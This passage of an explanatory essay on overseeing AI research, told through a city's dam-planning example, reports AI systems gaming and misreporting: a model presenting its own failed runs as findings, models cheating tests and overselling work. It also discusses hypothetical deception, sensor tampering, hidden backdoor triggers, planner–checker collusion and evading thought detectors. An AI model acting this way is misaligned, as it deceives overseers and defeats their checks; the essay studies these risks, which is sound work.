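Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The AI system's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas that final difference could be due to chance.

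A small part of the fall came from proposed studies that were too expensive to run. Six of the AI system's ideas included studies with human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. The bigger reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal mostly assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea was exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once reviewers had the results, they could see when a method hardly beat a simple alternative. They also noticed when comparisons were missing or a method needed a lot of computing, problems that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

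Most ratings of the proposals correlated only weakly with ratings of the finished projects. Among the AI system's ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as finished projects. A council that funded the three most exciting of its 200 proposals might do little better than one that drew lots. Newer AI systems probably have better ideas than the one in this study, but that wouldn't make it easier for a reviewer to predict how an experiment will turn out.

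### Predicting which idea will work

Experts also struggle with much narrower questions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs from language research. Their majority vote was right on 22 of them (48.9%), no better than chance.

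A version of GPT-4.1 that could search older papers was right on 29 of the 45, or 64.4%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs from several fields, it was right 77% of the time. Wen and colleagues had first trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, and without that training it scored about 52%. Its skill therefore came from outcome feedback, which is plentiful for short AI experiments, but nobody has records of 6,000 finished thirty-year research programmes to train on.

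A model could score well on such pairs by always choosing the newer method, since papers usually report that their own method wins. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also tested the model on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and it was right on 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

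In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on similar data. It also reached 77% on new pairs from language research, but all their versions scored below 50% on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Their scoring is strict, because an answer counts only if the model picks the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Even so, it is doubtful that a forecaster trained on language research could judge projects about silt well.

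Mule and colleagues also trained some versions to explain their choices. One of the most accurate often produced the explanation that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. An overseer could use such a model's choices but would learn nothing from its explanations.

General-purpose models have become better at this kind of forecast without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, which probably made the direction easier to predict than if all 269 had been attempts at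 improvement.

Bansal and colleagues also estimate how useful such predictions are for choosing among many ideas. Let R² be the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that a forecaster ranks highest brings on average

√R²

of the gain that the best idea would have brought, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49, so its favourite would bring about 70% of the possible gain. But all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. An overseer who compared predicted gains with costs would therefore reject some expensive projects that were worth the money.

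How much this helps the city depends on whether it can test projects before committing to them. Suppose 20 of its 200 projects would work, and a forecaster classifies each project correctly 77% of the time. The forecaster would shortlist about 15 of the good projects and 41 of the bad ones, which raises the share of good projects from 10% to 27%. If the city can run a small trial of each shortlisted project, it needs about 56 trials instead of 200. If it has to pick three from the shortlist and commit to them for a decade, there is still nearly a 40% chance that all three will fail.

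### Running experiments and choosing problems

Forecasting one result is only a small part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI systems can choose a series of experiments and learn from the results. On eight problems in AI research, a human expert or a model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI system wrote the code and reported back. Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

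These problems have very quick feedback, because scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, so the models had to judge their own progress. The efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. The city's silt research would be more like the problems without scores, since it has no score for the state of the reservoir in 2050.

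In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It could therefore pursue a direction for a long time because of one lucky result.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and didn't measure how well models pick problems worth solving. Picking such problems is much closer to what a council does when it decides between planting trees and flushing silt. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. They suggest testing AI systems on projects that finished after the systems' training data ends, for example by giving a system the notes and code from the middle of a project and seeing how well it continues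 the work. This would provide feedback on outcomes without the wait, but only for fairly recent projects, and the value of a research direction may take decades to show.

Studying a subject doesn't necessarily make AI systems better judges of their own proposals. *rTaste* (2026) describes six models that each read a recent paper, proposed small follow-up experiments and forecast whether the results would pass a threshold. Although these models had done their own reading and searching, their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that saw only the paper and the written proposals. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

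Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own work, including planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

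One failure from that round shows how a false result can reach an overseer. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only its conclusions might have started a research programme to explain the failures.

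Newer models took the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for a council that wants an AI system to choose between the system's proposals and an engineer's. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias when models predicted measurable effects, so the council may get fairer answers by asking how much silt each project would remove instead of which proposal is better.

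### Deciding whether the next AI system is safe

If the city funds three useless silt projects, it loses money and time but can still fund others. AI alignment research, however, can lead to irreversible decisions. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of the research on whether their successors are safe. Each system helps people study the next one, and if that one is judged safe, the developers use it to study the one after.

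Each round of research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. The developers need the estimated risk to be both low and calibrated. If they approved many systems with an estimated risk of 1%, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming.

Nobody can measure this risk directly, because that would mean putting a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and seeing what it does. Researchers use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signs of deception in a system's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the system's behavior in real use. Economists who use early employment to predict later careers can check their method against old records that cover both, but no such records exist for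 a system more capable than any before it.

This judgement is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues think people get such judgements systematically wrong. Research that looks crisp also requires them. An AI system that automatically searches another system for bad behaviour has to decide what behaviour to look for, how to set up the situations, and whether an ambiguous answer counts. Even if the code has no errors, the search may miss the behaviour that matters.

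### Why errors would survive review

Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find than a human researcher's. One reason is that training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss. Another is that AI systems make mistakes no human colleague would make. For example, an AI system might store a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the system under test could see the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer might read every line of the analysis and never look at the file name.

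AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of it may use concepts people can't follow. Eventually AI systems may invent the measures as well as the methods. A hidden fault in one measure would then affect every later study that tries to score better on it.

Later research might expose such errors, as it did with the aether, but perhaps only after developers had released a dangerous system. This worry applies most clearly to the final decision to release. Until then, researchers can correct one another and experiment on weaker systems, whose bad behaviour is often easy to spot. The dispute about first critical tries is over whether they can learn enough that way.

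Bowkis and colleagues offer examples and reasoning but don't estimate how often a false assessment would go undetected. Their account of how evidence could mislead people can, however, be worked through with numbers.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Imagine that, before any research, a new AI system is as likely to be dangerous as not. Researchers then carry out ten studies, and each one halves the odds of danger. If the studies are independent, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to

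(1/2)^10 to 1, or 1 to 1,024,

which is a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the studies are worthless, because they would look reassuring whether the system was dangerous or not. To keep the sum simple, let a safe system always produce ten reassuring studies. A dangerous one produces them with probability

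0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

The even odds therefore become 0.101 to 1, and the probability of danger is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. This is about ninety times the first answer, even though no study contains a mistake apart from the assumption they all share.

More studies of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk, which would still be about 9% with a hundred of them instead of ten. But a single study that also halved the odds without relying on the theory would lower it to about 5%. If researchers tested the theory until it had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the original ten studies would leave a risk of about 1%. An overseer with a limited budget should therefore look for different kinds of evidence, or check the shared assumption, before paying for another study like the others.

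Real experts can depend on one another this much. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a test in which 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 experiments comparing versions of web pages. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Yet they agreed strongly with each other. The number of independent judgements that n correlated ones are worth is

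n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between them. With 15 people and a correlation of 0.54, the answer is about 1.8. A thousand such people would still be worth less than two. Panels of AI judges did no better, with 16 votes worth about two.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to be more correlated than human ones, because copies of a model share its training and often its blind spots. Some correlations are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others may appear only across larger groups of papers, even when no two papers in the group are correlated. A new development can also create correlations suddenly. For example, if the next system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible fails at the same time.

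An overseer could ask an AI system to select the few most important studies. This would make the links easier to understand, but a lot would depend on the selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI system could instead produce a handful of new studies that capture what the whole collection has found. A second AI system would read only those and try to predict the collection's other conclusions, and the developers would reward the first system for how well the second predicted them. People would have much less to read, but if the whole collection shared a false assumption, the first system could earn a high reward by repeating it in the new studies.

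AI assistance could help more safely by listing each study's assumptions, so that people can see which ones recur. Combining the answers would still be difficult. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing scalable oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating alignment research. His 2025 essay distinguished research that people can check with experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, where neither is available. He argued that AI systems could safely do a lot of the checkable research first, and that the results would help people automate the rest. For example, experiments could show which forms of AI-assisted review catch errors that researchers have planted.

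They could also show when a skill carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues regard this transfer as one of the main routes to trustworthy AI researchers, but they see a difficulty. Developers might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, a perfect score in training won't reveal the problem.

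*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, shows how much AI systems can already do when results are measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Opus worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour per attempt, and saw one another's scores.

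Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. On each of them, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result),

where 1 is a perfect result. A method that raised a result from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark, so an AI researcher couldn't win by doing very well on a single test. The evaluation also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

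The AI researchers made steady progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their highest-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the fault in longer conversations with an AI auditor. But when the AI researchers improved a method against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

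For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI score was also the highest of about 150 attempts, so some of the AI's lead is luck. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

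Chen and colleagues acknowledge the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but consider their own task comparatively safe because they judge methods by benchmark scores rather than fallible human judgment. This works well for checking whether a method raises the scores. But people still had to decide that these benchmarks measure deception or flattery well enough, and for some of them another language model grades the answers. The unseen benchmarks and the audits make it much more likely that the improvement is real. They don't show how many other faults nobody has thought to test for, which a developer has to estimate in an overall safety assessment.

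The study therefore supports the first part of Carlsmith's argument better than the second. AI systems can do useful alignment research when experiments can settle whether it worked, but it is not yet clear how far this will help with questions that experiments can't settle.

Some experience with current systems is reason for caution about those questions. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described AI systems overselling their work on tasks that are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite his observations alongside cases of convincing but false mathematical proofs. They note that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

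Chen and colleagues made it hard for their AI researchers to oversell their work. Each one had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. A monitor compared the description with the code, and a separate program calculated the score. The city could do something similar for a silt project by having the planner write down how much silt the first flushing should remove and having someone else measure it. But if an AI system argues that a safety assessment has covered every important risk, the argument is the only result, and there is no measurement to check it against.

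## Whether some failures would escape any overseer

When there is no measurement to check an argument against, people can only read it and decide whether to believe it. Yudkowsky thinks this can't work for the plans that would matter most. In his essay on the MIRI website, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. The AI system is more capable than people in the field where it works, so it considers options that they would never think of.
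2. Its outputs take effect only by passing through the real world, which people understand only in part.
3. A plan that achieves something people can't already do must rely on facts about the world that they don't know.
4. People who don't know those facts can't work out everything the plan will do.

He concludes that people can't tell by inspecting such a plan whether it is safe. They could trace all its effects in advance only if the system that wrote it were much weaker than they are in that field.

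Yudkowsky has in mind a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip that AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it takes only slightly more power than a real solution would. A dam is far more modest, but a weaker form of the argument still applies to it, because the city turned to the planner hoping for a plan its own engineers wouldn't have produced.

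Yudkowsky compares the overseers to people in the thirteenth century who are given the design of an air conditioner. Even with correct drawings, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. But whoever brought the drawings could also bring a pump and let them feel that air heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. People can often learn an unfamiliar fact once somebody tells them what to test. His conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, that the planner won't explain the missing facts or that people can't follow or trust its explanation. He does assume something like this, since he has in mind a system that may be trying to fool its overseers. He points out that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan made by a hostile human as clever as themselves.

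He also writes that none of the problems on his list is impossible to solve in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. So he is arguing only that some failures would escape the overseers people are likely to have in time, not that they would escape any overseer.

### Whether checking is easier than inventing

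In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost all research and development. He also doubts that a pivotal act is necessary, since AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. If he is right, overseers would have to check many modest proposals, similar to work that people already check, instead of one enormous plan.

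Elsewhere he has given everyday examples: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such examples mislead. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers objects in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. When he researches one in depth, he writes, he usually finds flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He hadn't noticed them because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. Some flaws show up late, as when a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle and, hours later, it takes some thought to work out why his neck hurts. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to get work that is bad in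 similarly hidden ways.

Readers answered that he was still better off buying a refrigerator than building one. That is true, but it doesn't refute him, because checking can be much easier than inventing and still not be good enough. If the council can check plans more easily than it can write them, it has a reason to let the planner write them. But before approving a dam that it can't undo, the council also needs to know how often its checks miss a fatal flaw, which it can't learn by comparing the difficulty of checking with that of inventing.

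The two men also disagree about what makes checking easy. Wentworth says it is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because people in those fields have found robust formulations of the concepts they care about, which alignment doesn't have yet. "At least one gate is closed" is such a formulation, so a proof can settle whether it is true. Nobody has one for "the plan will serve the city well". Christiano replied that people can recognise a good formulation much more easily than they can find one. He placed alignment somewhere between mathematics and fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. His reply is plausible when people can test a formulation on many examples. The council could test a proposed definition of a fair water price on last year's bills, but it can't test a definition of a good outcome on the people who will live in the city in 2050.

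Even a known outcome may leave the cause unclear. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product. It works only if every part does, and the company can't test the whole thing beforehand. Suppose each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a bad part. The product then fails with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

If it does fail, the chance that a particular worker made a bad part rises only from 1% to 0.01/0.63, or about 1.6%. The city would learn similarly little from a water shortage in 2050 about which of a hundred assumptions had been wrong, unless it paid for a long investigation.

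### Sending back what nobody can check

Wentworth also gives a mathematical counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this limit to nearly every question about what programs do, and Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of it for program analysers and verifiers in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. Christiano answered that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. It can ask for one that obviously stops and reject any whose behaviour it can't work out.

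An overseer can therefore be safe from some flaws without detecting them. Suppose the planner adds a secret trigger to the gate software, so that both gates open if someone enters two prime numbers whose product is a certain 600-digit number. The planner only had to multiply the primes to get that number, but even a more capable overseer would need far longer than anyone can wait to recover them from it, at least with publicly known methods. The overseer can still stay safe if it notices an unexplained condition in the program and refuses to approve it.

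Under this rule, the city also rejects some sound plans. Yudkowsky's view implies that it would have to reject every plan worth having, because no plan powerful enough to matter is simple enough to check. Much of his disagreement with Christiano is about how many useful plans would be left.

Wentworth objected that an adversary would look for plans that seem perfectly clear, so the overseer would never think to send them back. Christiano answered that overseers will have AI critics, and that people can usually confirm a flaw once somebody points to it. In results he had looked at from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth countered that if some tricks were so good that even a correct explanation didn't convince people, nobody would know about them. Christiano suggested looking for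 tricks that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, in software where a working attack settles the argument. This would be a good experiment for gate software, but not for dam sites.

### Four ways the water plan could do harm

A harm can escape notice for quite different reasons, though both sides talk about checking in general. If the council finds nothing wrong with the water plan and the plan still does harm, the possible reasons depend on what anyone could have known on the day of the vote.

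| On the day of the vote | Example | Could a capable enough overseer find the harm in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| **The planner knows of the harm and hides it** | The silt gauges will stay clear while the rest of the reservoir fills up. | Yes, if it has the planner's information |
| **The planner hasn't worked it out, but existing records would reveal it** | The dam will dry up the wells of a village downstream. | Yes |
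| **Nothing that exists yet settles the matter** | The city's biggest employer will leave in 2043. | No, it can only estimate the risk |
| **The harm depends on what the planner decides later** | The planner runs the gates, and in year 12 it starts hiding leaks. | No, it would have to examine the planner |

### When the planner knows and doesn't say

If the planner knows of the harm, the overseer needs a way to extract that knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how this problem can arise. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show after each possible series of actions, then search for the series whose predicted pictures look best to people. A series can look good because everything goes well or because it tampers with the cameras. The model may "know" about the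 tampering, in the sense that its predictions depend on it, but people looking at the pictures can't see it.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* uses the example of a diamond in a vault to explain the problem. An AI system operates traps to stop a robber, but the robber or the system might tamper with the cameras that people use to check on the diamond. Similarly, if the planner in the water example searches for a flushing schedule that gives good readings, it may find one that keeps the area around the silt gauges clean for thirty years while the rest of the reservoir fills with silt.

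Developers could train another component, a reporter, to answer questions about the information in the prediction model. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* distinguishes two reporters that such training might produce. One is a direct translator, which reports that information, and the other is a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after seeing the predicted pictures. If the robber has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

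Developers can reward correct answers only where they know the truth themselves. In those cases, a reporter that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that tells its questioners what they already think is true. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, the rewards therefore don't favor the truthful reporter.

If the people supplying the answers make mistakes, training can even favour the wrong reporter. Suppose engineers answer 10,000 training questions about old reservoirs and get 100 of them wrong. A direct translator would match 9,900 of their answers, while a perfect human simulator would match all 10,000.

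One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator always says the diamond is there when the picture looks normal. ARC found a counterexample. If a person looking at a normal picture would give the diamond a 2% chance of being gone, the reporter could use the numbers inside the prediction model as a source of randomness and answer "gone" in 2% of such cases. Its answers would vary as a truthful reporter's might, but they would not depend on whether the robber had taken the diamond.

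*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a human one. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano warns that an AI system might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. He adds that most known training strategies seem to work only for questions that people could answer themselves with a lot more computing power. His view here is close to Yudkowsky's premise about facts that people don't know, but he is more hopeful about finding a solution.

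### A checker that learns from the same data

An AI checker could do better than people if it had learned everything the planner has. In a debate with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano described a simple way to arrange this, using a single model with two outputs. One proposes plans and is rewarded when people expect the plans to have good consequences. The other answers people's questions about those consequences and is rewarded when they judge its answers accurate. Both are trained on the same data, including the results of every experiment the planner runs.

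Alfour imagined a checker that learns to judge plans up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm comes too late for the checker to foresee, so the checker approves it. Christiano asked what would give the planner longer foresight without giving it to the checker, since any new skill inside the model would be available to both.

This reply is strong against the worry that the checker will be less capable, but weaker against the worry that it won't report information it has. Even if the model contains the fact about the silt, the checker could still answer as a human simulator would. Christiano said his own research concentrates on such cases.

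Alfour also worried that a planner might come to do much of its thinking outside the model, in notes, tools and other AI systems. Christiano agreed in principle that even a pencil and paper can make new kinds of thinking possible, and that a model combined with such aids could disempower people even if nothing inside the model represented that aim. He thought this was mainly a problem for later AI systems to solve, and that people should concentrate on making the earlier ones trustworthy.

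Another objection, from Yudkowsky, is that the planner and the checker might make a deal. If neither wants what people want, the planner could promise the checker a share of its gains for approving the plan. Christiano answers that developers needn't rely on what the checker wants, because they can train many systems and select those that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. As in debate, this works only where people can tell sound objections from merely persuasive ones.

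An overseer with the same measurements as the planner and at least the same ability could detect a harm that the planner hides, because it could work out for itself that the reservoir will silt up. An overseer that lacks the measurements or the ability would have to elicit what the planner knows, which is the likely situation if the city hired the planner for its superior knowledge.

### When nobody has looked

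A planner trained to supply water cheaply might never calculate what the dam does to wells downstream. Yudkowsky similarly stresses that an AI system may hurt people without hating them, simply by pursuing something else. If the council asks the planner whether it knows of any harm to the villages, it can truthfully say no, so even perfect elicitation would not reveal the problem. But the well records and geological maps already exist, and an assistant that compared them could find the problem before the vote.

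Greater capability is the right remedy here, as it was for the bug that stayed in OpenBSD for 27 years. Christiano's claim about checking also holds up well, because once a critic mentions the wells, a hydrologist can confirm the danger. Confirming that a plan contains no such harm is harder. Suppose it contains 20, and a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A second, equally good reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes raises the chance of finding each harm to 99%, and the chance of finding them all to about 82%. A copy of the first reviewer would add much less because it would tend to miss the same harms.

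### When the facts don't exist yet

If the employer's managers haven't considered leaving, no document or measurement shows whether the employer will leave, so even an overseer far more capable than the planner would miss the departure. This harm is strictly undetectable at any capability gap, but the planner can't have specifically intended it either, because nobody could foresee it.

An overseer can still find out how much the plan depends on the employer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the employer leaves. If it does, the city would lose 100 million euros with the dam, or 10 million with a set of smaller wells, so the expected losses are 30 million and 3 million. The council can consider this difference without knowing what the employer will do. A hostile planner could also exploit it by recommending the more fragile plan without knowing what would eventually break it, but a good overseer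 could notice that the plan is fragile.

People can also be too quick to say that nobody could have known. A council that had seen only the official survey might have called the early silting unforeseeable, although a few samples taken during a flood would have revealed it. An overseer can't always tell whether the information doesn't exist or whether nobody has collected it.

Waiting to see a plan's consequences may not reveal some harms. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano mentions bad actions whose consequences people can't recognise for many years. By then the world may be too complex for them to judge whether those consequences are good or bad. Neither the advance check nor the later feedback would catch such an action.

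### When the harm depends on later choices

If the planner runs the gates for thirty years, no overseer can check its later decisions by reviewing the drawings, so the council has to ask what kind of system it is putting in charge.

Christiano and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, debated how much training and testing can reveal about this. They compared two motives a system might learn, to follow people's instructions or to do whatever those people would rate highly. At the dam, both motives lead to the same careful work as long as the engineers would notice anything else, but the behaviour differs once the planner can get a better rating by hiding a leak than by reporting it.

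A long record of good behaviour can't help the council distinguish the motives before then. If the council starts with even odds between the two motives, and a faultless week is equally likely under each, the odds are still even after 500 faultless weeks.

Christiano imagined developers who train a system on people's judgements after one week and decide whether to use it based on judgements after one year, but who ultimately care about judgements after a hundred years. A system that had learned to please its raters might pass the one-year test easily. He thought that if training had already covered horizons from one second to one month, a more than millionfold increase, then going from one month to two years would not be much of an extra step, since it is only a 24-fold increase. He also stressed that developers couldn't find out by experiment which training methods produce a better motive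 than pleasing raters, because systems that aim to please raters would also look good over long periods.

Ngo was more optimistic. During training, a system constantly sees people's instructions but may never see its own rewards, so he thought it would more naturally learn to care about the instructions. It would also be bad at fooling people for most of its training, and would have little chance to learn that deception works. He expected people to study a system in use far more thoroughly than any one training example, perhaps with thousands of researchers working for years. The system would never have trained on those studies. Few motives would lead it to do well both in training and in the studies, and following instructions is one of them.

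Christiano replied that models already respond to quirks of the people and procedures that rate them. He was uncertain whether a serious effort would produce the intended kind of motive. He usually argues to pessimists that the chance is at least 25% or 50%, and to optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%. He and Ngo agreed that the answer depends on how motives carry over from training to new situations, a question researchers had not explored enough.

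Ngo's argument about thorough study is most convincing for systems that do many similar tasks in many places, because researchers can compare a large number of cases. It is less reassuring about a planner that might get only one good chance in thirty years to hide a leak.

The council's experts could also try to look inside the planner. Yudkowsky objects that people don't understand the numbers that make up such systems, and that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts the detector misses. Christiano agrees that this research is hard but thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about it. If the planner already has a dangerous motive on the day of the vote, a capable enough overseer might find it by looking inside. But if the planner keeps learning while it runs the gates, the motive that matters in year 12 may not have formed by then.

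## Arranging work so that less has to be checked in advance

If nobody can tell when the council votes on the water plan how fast the valley will silt up, or what the planner will do in year 12, the council can ask for a different plan, in which mistakes show early and the city can still undo them. Economists have worked out what such a change is worth when people can quantify the outcomes.

### What it is worth to wait

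Suppose the dam costs 100 million euros. It will be worth 180 million if the valley silts up slowly and 40 million if it silts up quickly, and both are equally likely. On average the dam is worth 110 million, so building it now gains 10 million. Many cost-benefit studies would stop there and recommend building.

But suppose the city can first measure the river during a few floods and learn which kind of valley it has, and that this wait costs 5 million. Half the time it then builds the dam and gains 80 million. The other half it doesn't build. The average gain is

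0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 35 million euros.

Waiting doesn't make the dam any better. It is worth 25 million more than building now because the city avoids the bad dam.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, introduced this idea for land that people can develop but never restore. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the basic version. Let θ stand for whatever is still unknown, and let B(1, θ) and B(0, θ) be the later benefits of building and of not building. Being able to decide after learning θ is worth

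E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The first term is the average result of learning and then choosing, which is 40 million for the dam. The second is the result of choosing by averages alone, which is 10 million. The difference, 30 million before the cost of waiting, is the option value. It can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information. It also doesn't depend on the city being cautious, since the calculation uses only averages.

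An irreversible step can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility is only one more consideration to weigh against the other costs and benefits. If the bad dam were worth 95 million instead of 40 million, building now would gain 37.5 million on average, while waiting would still gain only 35 million. The effect can also be modest in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica where option value justified protecting more forest but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly.

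### What the city has to learn in the meantime

Waiting helps only if the city learns something that could change its decision. As the OECD chapter points out, delay has no benefit if the ignorance can't be resolved. In that case, the city would build the same dam later and gain 5 million instead of 10.

Most surveys fall in between. If the survey is right 75% of the time, waiting gains 17.5 million on average. If it is right less than about 64% of the time, the city does better to build at once. AI assistance can therefore increase the value of waiting by designing a more accurate survey, or reduce its cost by getting the answer sooner.

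Sometimes people can learn what they need to know about a project only by starting it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is offshore oil in California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but not necessarily for doing all of it at once. They think it is fairly uncommon to have to learn about environmental damage this way, because scientists can usually study the damage without causing it.

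The city's average gain from the dam depends on how much it has to spend before it learns how fast the valley silts up. If it learns this from the first 20 million euros of construction, it can pay the other 80 million in the good case and stop in the bad case, for an average gain of 0.5 × (180 − 80) − 20, or 30 million. If it learns nothing until it has spent 60 million, the average gain falls to 10 million, the same as if it had committed to the whole dam at the start, because by then finishing even the bad dam would cost no more than it is worth. Some projects provide this information only late because they don't work until they are mostly built, as with a half-built dam that holds no water.

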